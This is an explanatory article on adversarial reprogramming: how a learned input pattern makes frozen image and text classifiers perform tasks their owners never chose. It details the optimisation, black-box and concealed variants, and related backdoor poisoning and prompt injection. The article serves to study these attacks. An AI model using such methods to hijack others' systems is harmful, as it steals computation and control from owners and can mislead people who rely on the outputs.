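# Adversarial Reprogramming: Making a Neural Network Perform a Task Its Attacker Chose

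## What it means to reprogram a neural network

Adversarial reprogramming makes a trained neural network perform a task it wasn't trained for by changing only its input. The attacker surrounds each input with a fixed pattern computed for the new task, feeds the result to the network, and interprets the network's ordinary outputs as answers to the new task. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, then at Google Brain, introduced the idea and the name in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). They presented it as an attack and demonstrated it by making image classifiers count squares and read handwritten digits.

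### Classifiers, weights and gradients

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, called its labels. An image classifier takes a picture as an array of numbers, three per pixel, and outputs one number per label, which people read as probabilities. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, typically choose among 1,000 labels, including "white shark", "goldfish" and "ostrich".

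How a neural network turns an input into an output depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Training consists mostly of computing the gradient, moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating. A model is *frozen* once its weights no longer change.

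The same calculation works for the input. With the weights fixed, the gradient with respect to the input measures how the loss would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. The attacks described below start from this gradient.

### Changing a label with a small change to the input

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could also mislead a second network trained on different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe for such changes:

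$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the loss. Every pixel value changes by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, an $\epsilon$ equivalent to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record was enough to change the network's label for the paper's example picture. The paper's explanation is that an image has so many pixels that tiny changes, each chosen to raise the loss, add up to a large change in the output.

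Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the network gives the wrong label the attacker picked.

In both cases the attacker usually computes a new change for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that the attacker can instead compute one pattern per network and add it unaltered to every image. Across six ImageNet classifiers, these patterns changed the label on 78% to 94% of images that were not used to compute them, even though no pixel value moved by more than 10 and the largest value in a typical image is about 250. A single change that works on nearly all inputs is called a *universal perturbation*. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) combined universality with a target label, producing a printable sticker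 that makes a classifier report "toaster" for almost any scene that contains it.

### The definition

Reprogramming also uses one fixed addition to every input, but asks more of it. Write $f$ for the frozen model and $g$ for the new task, meaning the function that the reprogrammer wants computed. The inputs $x$ of the new task need not look like anything in the model's training data. Two more functions connect the new task to the model:

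- the *input transformation* $h_{\text{in}}$, which turns $x$ into a valid input for $f$;
- the *output mapping* $h_{\text{out}}$, which turns the model's original labels into answers to the new task.

To reprogram $f$ is to choose these two so that, for the inputs the new task will bring,

$$h_{\text{out}}(f(h_{\text{in}}(x))) \approx g(x).$$

Elsayed and colleagues write the two outer functions as $h_f$ and $h_g$, while *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$. The *adversarial program* is the learned, reusable part, which is normally inside $h_{\text{in}}$.

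Suppose the new task is to count the white squares in a picture 36 pixels wide, and the picture contains three. The input transformation places the picture in the middle of an image 299 pixels wide, the size the classifier expects, and fills the border around it with the program. The classifier processes the combined image and outputs "white shark". The output mapping is a lookup table, fixed in advance, that assigns the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers one to ten, regardless of what the labels mean. "White shark" is third on the list, so the answer is three squares. With the same border, a picture containing ten squares should produce "ostrich", the tenth label.

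To train the border, the attacker collects example pictures whose counts are already known and starts from an arbitrary border. For each batch of examples, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the border's pixels, adjusts the border to make the right labels more probable, and repeats. This is ordinary training, except that the border changes and the weights do not. After training, the attacker uses the same border for every new picture. The attacker only has to paste in the picture, submit the image and look up the returned label, so the target network does nearly all the computation.

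In *Model Reprogramming*, an overview of the field, Chen (2022) gives two conditions for the scheme to apply. The new task's inputs must be no larger than the model's, and the task must have no more labels than the model. For example, counting to ten needs only 10 of an ImageNet model's 1,000 labels, though the output mapping can also assign several of the original labels to one answer.

The program does not have to be small or hard to see, unlike the changes made in most adversarial examples, which are meant to escape notice. In the simplest case of reprogramming, the attacker submits the whole image and has no need to disguise it unless the network's owner checks the inputs.

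### Controlling an output and controlling a function

The toaster sticker and the square-counting border are both fixed patterns that work on many inputs. The sticker makes the classifier output "toaster", a label the attacker chose beforehand, whatever else is in view. The border has to make the output change correctly with the picture in the middle, without the attacker specifying the label for each new picture.

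Reprogramming is useful only because the network supplies answers the attacker does not have. The attacker needs known answers only for the training examples. Ordinary targeted attacks could also make a classifier give the label that matches the number of squares in an image. But the attacker would have to count the squares before computing a perturbation to force the right label, so the attack would be pointless.

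The success of a targeted attack is therefore measured by the share of inputs that get the chosen label, while the success of reprogramming is measured by accuracy on new inputs from the new task. For example, a border that made the network answer "white shark" every time would be a perfect targeted attack. On the task of counting squares, it would always give the same count, so if the numbers one to ten were equally common, it would be right one time in ten, no better than guessing.

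### Other ways to give a model a new task

The usual way to reuse a network is transfer learning, which applies what a model learned on one task to another. In fine-tuning, its most common form, the developer trains the model further on examples of the new task, changing some or all of its weights. A version that needs less computation trains only a new final layer, which converts the network's internal features into the new labels. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, point out that fine-tuning requires full knowledge of the model and full control over it. A reprogrammer works from outside the model and leaves its weights unchanged. The number of values to learn depends on the size of the input, not the size of the network, and is about 268,000 for a colour image 299 pixels square.

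Reprogramming can overlap with training a new final layer. Chen allows the output mapping to be a trainable layer, attached either to the model's outputs or to its last internal layer. Using such a mapping means training a new final layer and an input pattern together, and it takes further tests to tell which of them produced the result. The 2018 experiments avoided this problem by using a fixed table as the output mapping, so all of the adaptation had to come from the program.

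An attacker can also plant a new task in a model during training. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), separates the training stage from the deployment stage. In data poisoning, a training-stage attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples. This can create a backdoor, which ties a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image, to a label the attacker chose. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, poisoned a training set with disguised examples of an entire second task. One of their hijacked models, a classifier of celebrity photographs, also classified handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy, with no loss of accuracy on its own task. As in reprogramming, they used a table to translate the model's labels into digits. But in their attack the owner unknowingly trains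 the second task into the weights, whereas reprogramming takes place at the deployment stage and works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

### Who owns, who supplies, who reads, who is harmed

Cases called reprogramming, and cases that resemble it, differ in who owns the model, who supplies the input, who uses the output, and who is harmed. In a familiar adversarial example, a sticker makes a self-driving car react to a stop sign that is not there. The attacker supplies part of the input, the car's control system uses the output, and the wrong output endangers people on the road.

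In the threat that Elsayed and colleagues described, a company owns the model, and an attacker supplies the input and reads an output that is correct for the attacker's purposes. The owner loses computing time or control over what the model is used for. In their example, an attacker uses a photo service's cloud-based classifier to solve captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, and so opens spam accounts. Stealing computing time this way is a case of *parasitic computation*, in which someone uses the normal interface of another party's system to run their own calculations. They considered it a further major danger that an attacker might use the model for something its provider's ethical rules forbid.

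Salem and colleagues make a similar point about hijacked models, whose owner might take the blame for an illegal service. They also report that hosting a model with Google in Europe cost between 11 cents and 2.44 dollars an hour when they wrote. At those rates, saving the hosting cost of one small classifier is a weak motive, and loss of control looks like the more serious part of the threat.

Reprogramming has no victim if the model's owner does it or agrees to it. If the attacker supplies only part of the input and someone else relies on the output, reprogramming is close to prompt injection, in which text placed in a language model's input displaces the task its developer or user set.

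### White-box and black-box access

A person with *white-box* access to a model knows its architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A person with *black-box* access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, like a customer of an online prediction service. Some recent papers, including one by Zhang and colleagues, call these "glass-box" and "closed-box" access.

The original attack assumed white-box access because computing the border takes gradients, although using the finished border takes only black-box access. The experiments therefore did not match the captcha story, since a cloud service does not normally release its weights. Two years later, Tsai and colleagues removed the need for white-box access with zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the gradient by altering the program slightly, querying the model again and comparing the results. *Everyone's a little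 bit racist* (2026), a paper on a different black-box attack, still describes reprogramming as typically needing gradients.

Black-box services also differ in how much output they return. Some return a probability for every label, so an attacker can tell whether a small change to the program helped even when the top label stays the same. Others return only the top label. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) takes this label-only case as the main setting for its theory.

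### From attack to tool

Tsai, Chen and Ho wanted to classify medical images, for which labelled examples are scarce, by reusing a strong model that they could not retrain. They kept the word "adversarial" in the name of their method. By the time of Chen's overview, the technique was called "model reprogramming", a resource-efficient way to reuse a model in a field with little data, with the 2018 attack as its acknowledged origin. Researchers who work with images also call it visual reprogramming or visual prompting. The technique still uses a frozen model, a learned addition to the input and an output mapping, but its purpose has changed, and using it no longer implies wronging anyone.

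Reprogramming can still be used for harm when it goes by the milder name "model reprogramming". *ReproMIA* (2026) defines the term in the standard way, then uses the technique to attack privacy by working out whether a given record was in a model's training data.

The term has also broadened. In *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "model reprogramming" and "prompt tuning" interchangeably or with conflicting definitions. They propose "reprogrammability" as a term for every method that redirects a fixed model through its inputs, internal representations and outputs. This includes written instructions and worked examples in a prompt, so typing a request to a chatbot would count. In the much narrower 2018 sense, an optimiser computes the program, and the model was never trained to take instructions.

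## ImageNet classifiers made to count squares and read digits

Elsayed and colleagues tested reprogramming on six ImageNet classifiers whose weights anyone could download, three from the Inception family and three from the ResNet family. All six are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and build up an answer from groups of neighbouring pixels. Their top label was correct for 76% to 80% of ImageNet photographs.

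The new tasks were counting white squares, reading handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and classifying the tiny colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The team trained a separate program for each combination of network and task, using full access to the network's weights.

### The program, the combined image and the loss

The program is an image the size of the network's input, with the middle blanked out:

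$$P = \tanh(W \odot M)$$

$W$ holds the numbers that training adjusts, three for each pixel (red, green and blue) of an image $n$ pixels wide and $n$ high. $M$ is a mask of the same shape, with 0 in the middle, where the new task's picture will go, and 1 everywhere else. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry, which sets the middle to zero. The function tanh then maps every number to between −1 and 1, the range the networks use for pixel values, so training can change $W$ freely without producing a pixel value outside that range. Since tanh(0) is 0, the program adds nothing to the middle.

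Elsayed and colleagues used the mask to make the program's action easier to see. It isn't essential, since a program can also overlap the picture.

The image that the attacker submits is

$$X_{\text{adv}} = \tilde{X} + P,$$

where $\tilde{X}$ is the new task's picture in the middle of an otherwise empty image.

Training uses the fixed table of labels in reverse, from answer to label: $h_g(y_{\text{adv}})$ is the label, or set of labels, that stands for the right answer $y_{\text{adv}}$. It looks for

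$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \left( -\log \Pr\left(h_g(y_{\text{adv}}) \mid X_{\text{adv}}\right) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2 \right).$$

The first term is close to 0 when the frozen network, given $X_{\text{adv}}$, assigns the right label a probability near 100%. It grows as that probability falls, to 2.3 at 10% and 6.9 at 0.1%. The network spreads its probability over all 1,000 labels, so a good program also has to keep the probability low for the 990 labels that don't stand for an answer. The second term is the sum of the squares of the numbers in $W$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ of 0.01 or 0.05. It discourages extreme values, to reduce the risk that the program fits the training examples at the expense of new ones. $\hat{W}$ is the $W$ that minimizes the sum of the two terms over the training examples.

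The border can change how the network processes the picture, even though the two never overlap. The first layer computes weighted sums over small patches of the image, and a fixed border adds a fixed amount to those sums. Elsayed and colleagues therefore describe the program as equivalent to a change in the first layer's biases, the constants that the layer adds to its sums. The border and picture begin to interact in later layers, where each unit draws on a wider region of the image. This interaction requires those layers to be nonlinear. In a linear model, the border could favour one answer over another but could not alter how the model processes the picture.

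### Counting squares from start to finish

The white squares in the counting pictures have black frames, are 9 pixels wide and sit at random on a grid of 16 positions. A few lines of code can draw these pictures and record the right count for each, so nobody has to collect or label training examples by hand.

A 36-by-36-pixel picture covers about 1.4% of the 299-by-299-pixel input. The surrounding frame has 88,105 pixels with three values each, so the attacker can set about 264,000 values.

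For the Inception networks, each training step used 200 pictures, 50 on each of four graphics processors. The team adjusted $W$ with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that sets the step size separately for each number in $W$. Over 100,000 steps, the program for each Inception network trained on about 20 million pictures. The ResNets used smaller batches, and their programs trained on 8 million pictures or fewer.

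The team then tested each network on 100,000 randomly generated pictures. Inception V4 miscounted the squares in about ten of them. The 152-layer ResNet did worst, with about 2,400 miscounts.

These figures can't show whether the program works on pictures it was not trained on. Sixteen grid positions and at most ten squares allow only 58,650 different pictures, so almost every test picture must have come up many times in training. Counting the squares is also easy, because they don't overlap and each adds the same amount of brightness. The experiment does establish that a fixed frame can make a network's output depend on something its designers never asked for, even though the output labels have nothing to do with it.

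The table gives the percentage accuracy of all six networks on their original task and on the new ones. The shuffled digits are MNIST digits with their pixels rearranged.

| Network | ImageNet | Counting | MNIST digits | Shuffled digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 78.0 | 99.93 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 |
| Inception V4 | 80.2 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 66.8 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 80.4 | 99.94 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 67.2 |
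| ResNet V2, 152 layers | 77.8 | 97.63 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 |
| ResNet V2, 101 layers | 77.0 | 98.43 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 63.0 |
| ResNet V2, 50 layers | 75.6 | 99.66 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 |

### Handwritten digits

MNIST comes with a separate set of test digits, so it can be used to check for memorisation, which the counting task could not. Elsayed and colleagues put each digit, 28 pixels wide, in the middle of a frame and again used the first ten ImageNet labels as the answers. The six networks read 95.0% to 97.5% of the test digits correctly. Accuracy on the test digits was never more than 0.3 percentage points below accuracy on the training digits, which rules out memorisation.

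Within weeks, the blog post *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* (2018) independently replicated the result on ResNet-18, a smaller network that the original paper did not cover. The reprogrammed network classified 96.8% of the digits correctly, using ten arbitrarily chosen ImageNet labels that differed from the original paper's. Accuracy rose to 97.9% when the blogger enlarged the digits to fill the whole input and laid the program over them.

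The blogger also tried the ResNet-18 program on AlexNet, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, but all three labelled almost every digit "jigsaw puzzle". Ordinary adversarial examples often work on a second network, so an attacker without access to the target can develop them on a substitute. This one failure is weak evidence that reprogramming transfers less readily. The programs that Elsayed and colleagues trained also looked different from network to network, although those for the ResNets shared some coarse texture.

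### Digits with their pixels shuffled

Handwritten digits, like photographs, have edges and curves, which the filters of an ImageNet classifier respond to. Reprogramming might work only because the new task resembles the old one in this way.

Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the digits, turning each one into an unrecognizable scatter of dots. A program can still learn to sort such images if the same rearrangement applies to every digit. All six networks reached about 97% accuracy. Four of them did slightly better than on the intact digits, which suggests that their programs had made little use of the digits' shapes.

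Transfer learning normally works best between similar tasks, because the network reuses features that both tasks need. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that this reuse doesn't fully explain reprogramming. An attacker's data apparently need not resemble the network's training data, which widens the range of tasks an attacker might try.

### Why CIFAR-10 was the hardest task

The six networks reached only 59% to 69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 300,000 training steps, three times as many as the counting task took. Accuracy was this low even though CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist of photographs of objects, and ImageNet has labels such as "airliner" and "trailer truck" that closely match CIFAR-10's classes. Evidently the program did not simply give the attacker access to the network's existing ability to recognize objects.

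The set-up made that knowledge hard to use. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and filled about 1% of the input, so its objects were far smaller than those in the photographs the networks had trained on. The table also paired ImageNet labels with CIFAR-10 classes regardless of meaning. A network that labelled a truck "trailer truck" would be marked wrong, because some unrelated label stood for trucks.

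*Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, a blog post, tested how the table matching ImageNet labels to CIFAR-10 classes affects accuracy. ResNet-18 reached 61.8% on CIFAR-10 with ten arbitrary labels. Accuracy rose to 67.6% when each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels was assigned to the CIFAR-10 class for which the network produced it most often. The post points out that "adversarial" is a loose description of this second approach, since "trailer truck" is a fair description of a truck.

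Elsayed and colleagues compare their CIFAR-10 results with those of fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel and the design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. They cite *How far can we go without convolution* (2015), in which Lin, Memisevic and Konda trained such networks on CIFAR-10 and reached between 56.8% and 69.6% accuracy. Adding shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training pictures raised this to 78.6%, about 10 points below a good convolutional network.

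This is a modest standard for a convolutional network that can distinguish 1,000 kinds of object. The results on shuffled digits fit the same pattern. Rearranging the pixels makes no difference to a fully connected network, and it made almost none to the reprogrammed networks. Together, the two results suggest that the programs used the networks mainly as a source of complicated functions of pixel values, and made little use of their knowledge of objects. Training on ImageNet still helped in some way, since programs for networks with random weights mostly did far worse.

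The comparison is also relevant to why an attacker would reprogram a network. Using a finished program requires almost no computation from the attacker, but Elsayed and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 program on six graphics processors, using gradients from a large network. Anyone with that equipment and the same labelled pictures could have trained a fully connected network instead. The smallest one that Lin and colleagues tried had about 2.4 million parameters and still worked reasonably well.

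### What held CIFAR-10 back

Elsayed and colleagues could not tell why their adversarial programs performed poorly on CIFAR-10. Programs of this kind may be unable to do better, or training may have failed to find better ones.

A third possibility is a shortage of examples. In their 2026 theory of reprogramming, Ye and colleagues distinguish the error caused by having too few examples from the error that would remain with unlimited examples. They also allow for training that stops short of the best fit. The 2018 figures are evidence against a shortage as the main cause, because the programs did not fit even their training pictures well. Accuracy on those pictures was only 60% to 73%, at most about 4 points above accuracy on the test pictures.

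Later results suggest that accuracy depended on how the picture was fed in and how the output was read. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) list 63.0% accuracy for a frozen ResNet-18 with the 2018 arrangement, which places a small picture inside a trained frame and uses an arbitrary one-to-one table to translate the network's labels into the new classes. They then left the program untrained and changed how they read the output. Their method computes the network's average scores on all 1,000 labels for each CIFAR-10 class, then assigns a new picture to the class whose average best matches its scores, allowing for how scores normally vary within a class.

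Reading all the scores this way gave 60.7% accuracy on small pictures, no better than the old arrangement. It gave 86.2% when the pictures were enlarged to 192 pixels across in the 224-pixel input, and a larger network reached 95.3%. Enlarging the pictures was not enough by itself. A trained program with a one-to-one table reached only 68.9% on pictures that filled the input. The frozen network's outputs contained most of the information needed to sort the photographs, but the attacker had to enlarge the pictures and use all the scores to get it.

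This method learns only the output mapping, so it isn't reprogramming in the 2018 sense. It also needs a service that returns every score, not just the top label. It worked less well on photographs of house numbers, where the larger network scored only 56.5%. Training a program for 20 rounds raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 60.6% to 84.7% on house numbers that filled the input. A learned program thus helped much more with digits, which are unlike ImageNet's categories, than with photographs of familiar objects.

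### A network trained to resist adversarial examples

Adversarial training is one of the most common defences against adversarial examples. The developer creates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed an Inception V3 network trained this way, and it read 97.52% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 97.53% for a reprogrammed Inception V3 that had no adversarial training.

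They suggest three reasons why the defence made no real difference:

- The attacker wants the network to do a new job, not to make a specific mistake.
- A program can change pixels by large amounts, while traditional adversarial examples involve small changes.
- The defence may be specific to the original data and fail to carry over to pictures from another task.

They did not test these reasons separately. Another, simpler reason is that the defence was weak against anyone who had the network's weights. The paper cites a method from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Tramèr and colleagues, whose tests on ImageNet let each pixel change by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels. Even within that limit, the defended networks were not robust to attackers who used the weights to refine their changes over several steps. Training a program also requires the weights and proceeds in steps. Elsayed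 and colleagues conclude that standard defences have little effect on reprogramming, but their evidence comes from one network and one task.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, used pictures of flowers, house numbers and textures to train input patterns for three other adversarially trained ImageNet models and an ordinary one. The patterns for the adversarially trained models contained recognisable shapes and textures, whereas those for the ordinary model looked like noise. The patterns still worked on the adversarially trained models, but with lower accuracy than on the ordinary model. These results suggest that adversarial training makes reprogramming less effective but does not prevent it.

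### Small, faint and hidden programs

The frames in the main experiments are large and garish, and anyone who looked at the images would notice them. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make the program less conspicuous. They reduced the number of pixels it occupied and limited how much it could change each one. They also hid both the program and the new task's picture inside an ordinary photograph. Reprogramming remained possible under these restrictions.

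Concealment would help an attacker get the program past an owner who checks the inputs, or slip it into an image that another person will submit. A filter that rejects strange-looking images would not be a dependable defence. But these tests still assumed that the attacker had the network's weights and controlled the exact pixel values it received. Such control over pixels may be hard to achieve outside a computer. The ResNet-18 blogger photographed a reprogrammed image of the digit 5 with a phone and gave the photograph to the same network. The network labelled it "jigsaw puzzle" instead of "Egyptian cat", the label that stood for five.

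### The dangers that the paper predicted

Besides the captcha scheme and breaches of a provider's ethical rules, Elsayed and colleagues warned that attackers might turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots. They demonstrated only harmless tasks on downloaded classifiers. But the method doesn't require the task to be harmless, so an attacker with the same access could choose one that the provider forbids.

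Elsayed and colleagues imagined an attacker reprogramming someone's phone by exposing it to a crafted image or sound, and noted that phone assistants had access to email, calendars, social media accounts and credit cards. An image classifier can only return labels, so making it count squares gives no direct evidence about a system that can send messages or spend money. The researchers also made clear that reprogramming does not give the attacker access to the computer running the network.

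Elsayed and colleagues predicted that an attacker could reprogram some recurrent neural networks to do many different tasks. These networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward from each step to the next. Some are Turing complete, meaning that they can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. The attacker would only need to find inputs that trigger a few simple operations: adding one to a counter, subtracting one from it, and shifting the network's attention to another part of the input if the counter is at zero. The attacker could then chain these operations into almost any calculation, such as mining cryptocurrency, without finding a separate program for each task.

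But errors accumulate along such a chain. The best accuracy in the counting experiment was 99.99%. If every operation were that reliable and errors were independent, a chain of 10,000 operations would finish without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Useful calculations can take many millions of operations. Elsayed and colleagues did no experiments with recurrent networks, and they left open whether reprogramming would work on text, audio or video.

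## Text classifiers given a new task by replacing words

Elsayed and colleagues left open whether reprogramming would work on text, and their method does not carry over directly. A text classifier takes a sequence of *tokens*, which may be words or single characters, from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can add a small learned offset to the pixels of an image but not to a sentence, because there are no intermediate values between tokens.

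Training has the same problem, because gradients also depend on tiny changes. Suppose a program scores every word and submits the one with the highest score. A tiny change in the scores nearly always leaves the same word on top, so the loss stays the same. Occasionally a different word comes out on top and the loss jumps. The attacker can't use either result to work out which way to adjust the program.

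*Adversarial Reprogramming of Sequence Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) avoids the first difficulty with a program that replaces every token of the input. It avoids the second by feeding the classifier blends of words during training.

### A table that replaces each token

The simplest program is a dictionary that assigns each token of the new task to a token in the frozen classifier's vocabulary. Neekhara and colleagues expected this to be too weak. A translation network that rewrites whole sentences would be powerful enough, but training and running it would take about as much computation as a new classifier, so the attacker would gain nothing. They chose a dictionary that also takes a token's neighbours into account, and called it context-based vocabulary remapping.

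Let $V_T$ be the vocabulary of the new task and $V_S$ that of the frozen classifier. The program is a table $\theta$ of size $k \times |V_T| \times |V_S|$, where the context size $k$ is the number of neighbouring tokens it considers at once, counting the token itself. With an odd $k$, the program considers $r = (k-1)/2$ neighbours on each side. For position $i$ in the input $t$, it computes

$$s_i = \sum_{d=-r}^{r} \theta_d(t_{i+d}), \qquad \pi_i = \mathrm{softmax}(s_i).$$

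With $k = 5$, the program uses the token at position $i$, the two before it and the two after it. For each of the five, it reads one row of the table, $\theta_d(t_{i+d})$, which holds a score for every word in $V_S$. It adds the five rows, converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function, and draws the replacement word at random according to those probabilities.

In the team's main example, a frozen network that classifies questions is used to identify which language a surname comes from. The surnames use 66 different characters and the question classifier has a vocabulary of 1,205 words, so the table has 5 × 66 × 1,205 entries, or about 398,000. A table with a separate row for every possible run of five characters would need 1.25 billion rows. Adding the rows avoids this, but a character at a given distance then always contributes the same scores, whatever the other four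 characters are.

Running the finished program takes only look-ups and additions, but the program can be larger than the network it reprograms. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the convolutional question classifier has roughly 240,000 weights, fewer than the program has entries. Another of the team's programs sorts Arabic tweets using a film-review classifier that has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The tweets have a vocabulary of 955, so the table has nearly 48 million entries, about 15 times the number of weights in the smallest recurrent version of that classifier.

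### Training through the choice of a word

The team trained the table with the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) developed in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* for networks that have to make discrete choices.

It first rewrites the random draw. For each word $n$, it takes a random number $u_n$ between 0 and 1 and computes $g_n = -\log(-\log u_n)$, known as Gumbel noise. It then chooses the word with the largest $\log \pi_n + g_n$. This picks each word with exactly the probability $\pi_n$ that the program gave it, but all the randomness now comes from $g_n$, which does not depend on the table.

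Choosing the largest value still blocks the gradient, so the next step replaces that choice with a softmax:

$$y_n = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_n + g_n)/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp((\log \pi_m + g_m)/\tau)}.$$

The result is a weight for every word in the vocabulary, with the weights summing to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly they spread. If three words have totals of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4, their weights are 43%, 35% and 21% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0.1, the first word gets 98%.

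The frozen classifier can process such a blend because its first layer converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Given weights instead of a single word, the layer averages the embeddings in those proportions. The average changes smoothly as the table changes, so the gradient can pass from the loss back through the classifier and the blend to $\theta$.

A high temperature keeps the gradients steady but produces a blend that resembles no real word, and the attacker can submit only real words later. Lowering the temperature brings the blend close to a real word but makes the gradients vary widely from one draw to the next. Jang and colleagues recommend starting high and going down. Neekhara and colleagues lowered the temperature from 2 to between 0.1 and 0.5 over 5 or 15 of the 500 passes through the training examples.

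Feeding in blends requires white-box access. The team also used a reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE to train programs from the returned labels alone, but these programs were less accurate.

### The surname Ryoo as a question

The question classifier sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. A fixed table matched its labels to the five languages: ENTITY stood for Korean, ABBREVIATION for Dutch, DESCRIPTION for Polish, LOCATION for Scottish and HUMAN for Portuguese.

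The program for the convolutional classifier turned the surname "Ryoo" into "white sport substance animal All off". The classifier labelled this sequence ENTITY, which the table maps to Korean, the correct answer. The four letters became the first four words. The last two words come from the positions just after the name, where the five-token window still includes some of its letters. The two o's became different words, "substance" and "animal", which a dictionary that ignored context could have produced only by chance.

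Some of the replacement words fit the label. The sequences for the Portuguese names "Henriques" and "Ferreiro" both contain "Who", which suits a question about a person, and the sequence for the Scottish name "Murphy" contains "world" and "city", which suit a question about a place. Others have no obvious connection to the label, such as "off", which ends all ten sequences printed in the paper, whatever the name's language. The classifier got one of the ten wrong. The Polish name "Maly" became "world attend home abb home is off", which it labelled LOCATION, the label that stood for Scottish.

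Several replacements, among them "abb", "exp", "ind" and "cremat", look like the question dataset's own codes for its subcategories rather than words people use in questions. "Ind" would stand for an individual person and "cremat" for creative works. "Sport", "substance" and "animal" also appear to be subcategories, all belonging to ENTITY. If the team left these codes in the text, the classifier had trained on inputs that contained a strong hint of the answer, and a program could steer it largely by supplying the right hint. That would make the surname result less impressive. It would also make question classification easier than it sounds in the experiments that used it as the new task.

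### Accuracy on three kinds of network

The team attacked convolutional text classifiers and two kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM can retain information over long sequences, and a bidirectional LSTM reads the text both forwards and backwards. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the white-box programs, all with a context size of 5. The last column gives the accuracy of a small classifier that the team trained on the new task without a frozen network.

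| Original task | New task | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional | One-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Surnames, 5 languages | 97.03 | 99.66 | 99.22 | 71.51 |
| Questions | Arabic tweets | 87.50 | 83.50 | 87.25 | 74.75 |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Questions | 95.23 | 97.15 | 97.61 | 83.77 |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Arabic tweets | 84.75 | 84.25 | 86.50 | 74.75 |
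| Film reviews | Arabic tweets | 88.25 | 86.75 | 87.00 | 74.75 |

The tweet task was to classify tweets as positive or negative. The original and new tasks could differ greatly. Film reviews average 247 words and the tweets about 10, and the surname classifiers take characters as input while the question and tweet tasks use words. The Arabic figures are all multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests a test set of about 400 tweets. If so, differences of a point or two in those rows mean little.

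The team varied the context size on the surname and tweet tasks. With a size of 1, which reduces the program to a plain dictionary, accuracy was much lower than with larger sizes. Larger contexts also made the table bigger, and the team judged 5 a reasonable compromise.

Networks of the same three kinds, trained from scratch on the new tasks, reached 99.8% to 99.9% on surnames, 96.7% to 98.3% on questions and 87.3% to 88.8% on tweets. Reprogramming came close to these figures but seldom beat them. The networks are small, so an attacker who had the labelled examples could easily have trained one.

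### What the frozen network contributes

A program with 398,000 trained entries might do the new task by itself, with the frozen network only passing on its answer. Neekhara and colleagues tested this with the one-layer classifier in the table. Its convolutional filters, like the program, cover five tokens at a time, and it averages their outputs over the whole text. It classified 71.5% of the surnames correctly, against at least 97% for the reprogrammed networks, and every white-box program was more accurate than it was. The team concluded that the programs exploit what the frozen networks have learned. Programs for untrained networks were less accurate, which the team took as further support.

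The comparison is unfair, though, because the program is about 240 times larger than such a classifier, which has only 5 × 66 × 5 = 1,650 weights for the surnames, with one filter per language. Its failure shows only that a tiny classifier can't do the task. A better test would keep the program and replace the frozen network with something trivial. The same group ran such a test three years later, in work that moved from text classifiers to image classifiers.

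### Text and DNA drawn as images

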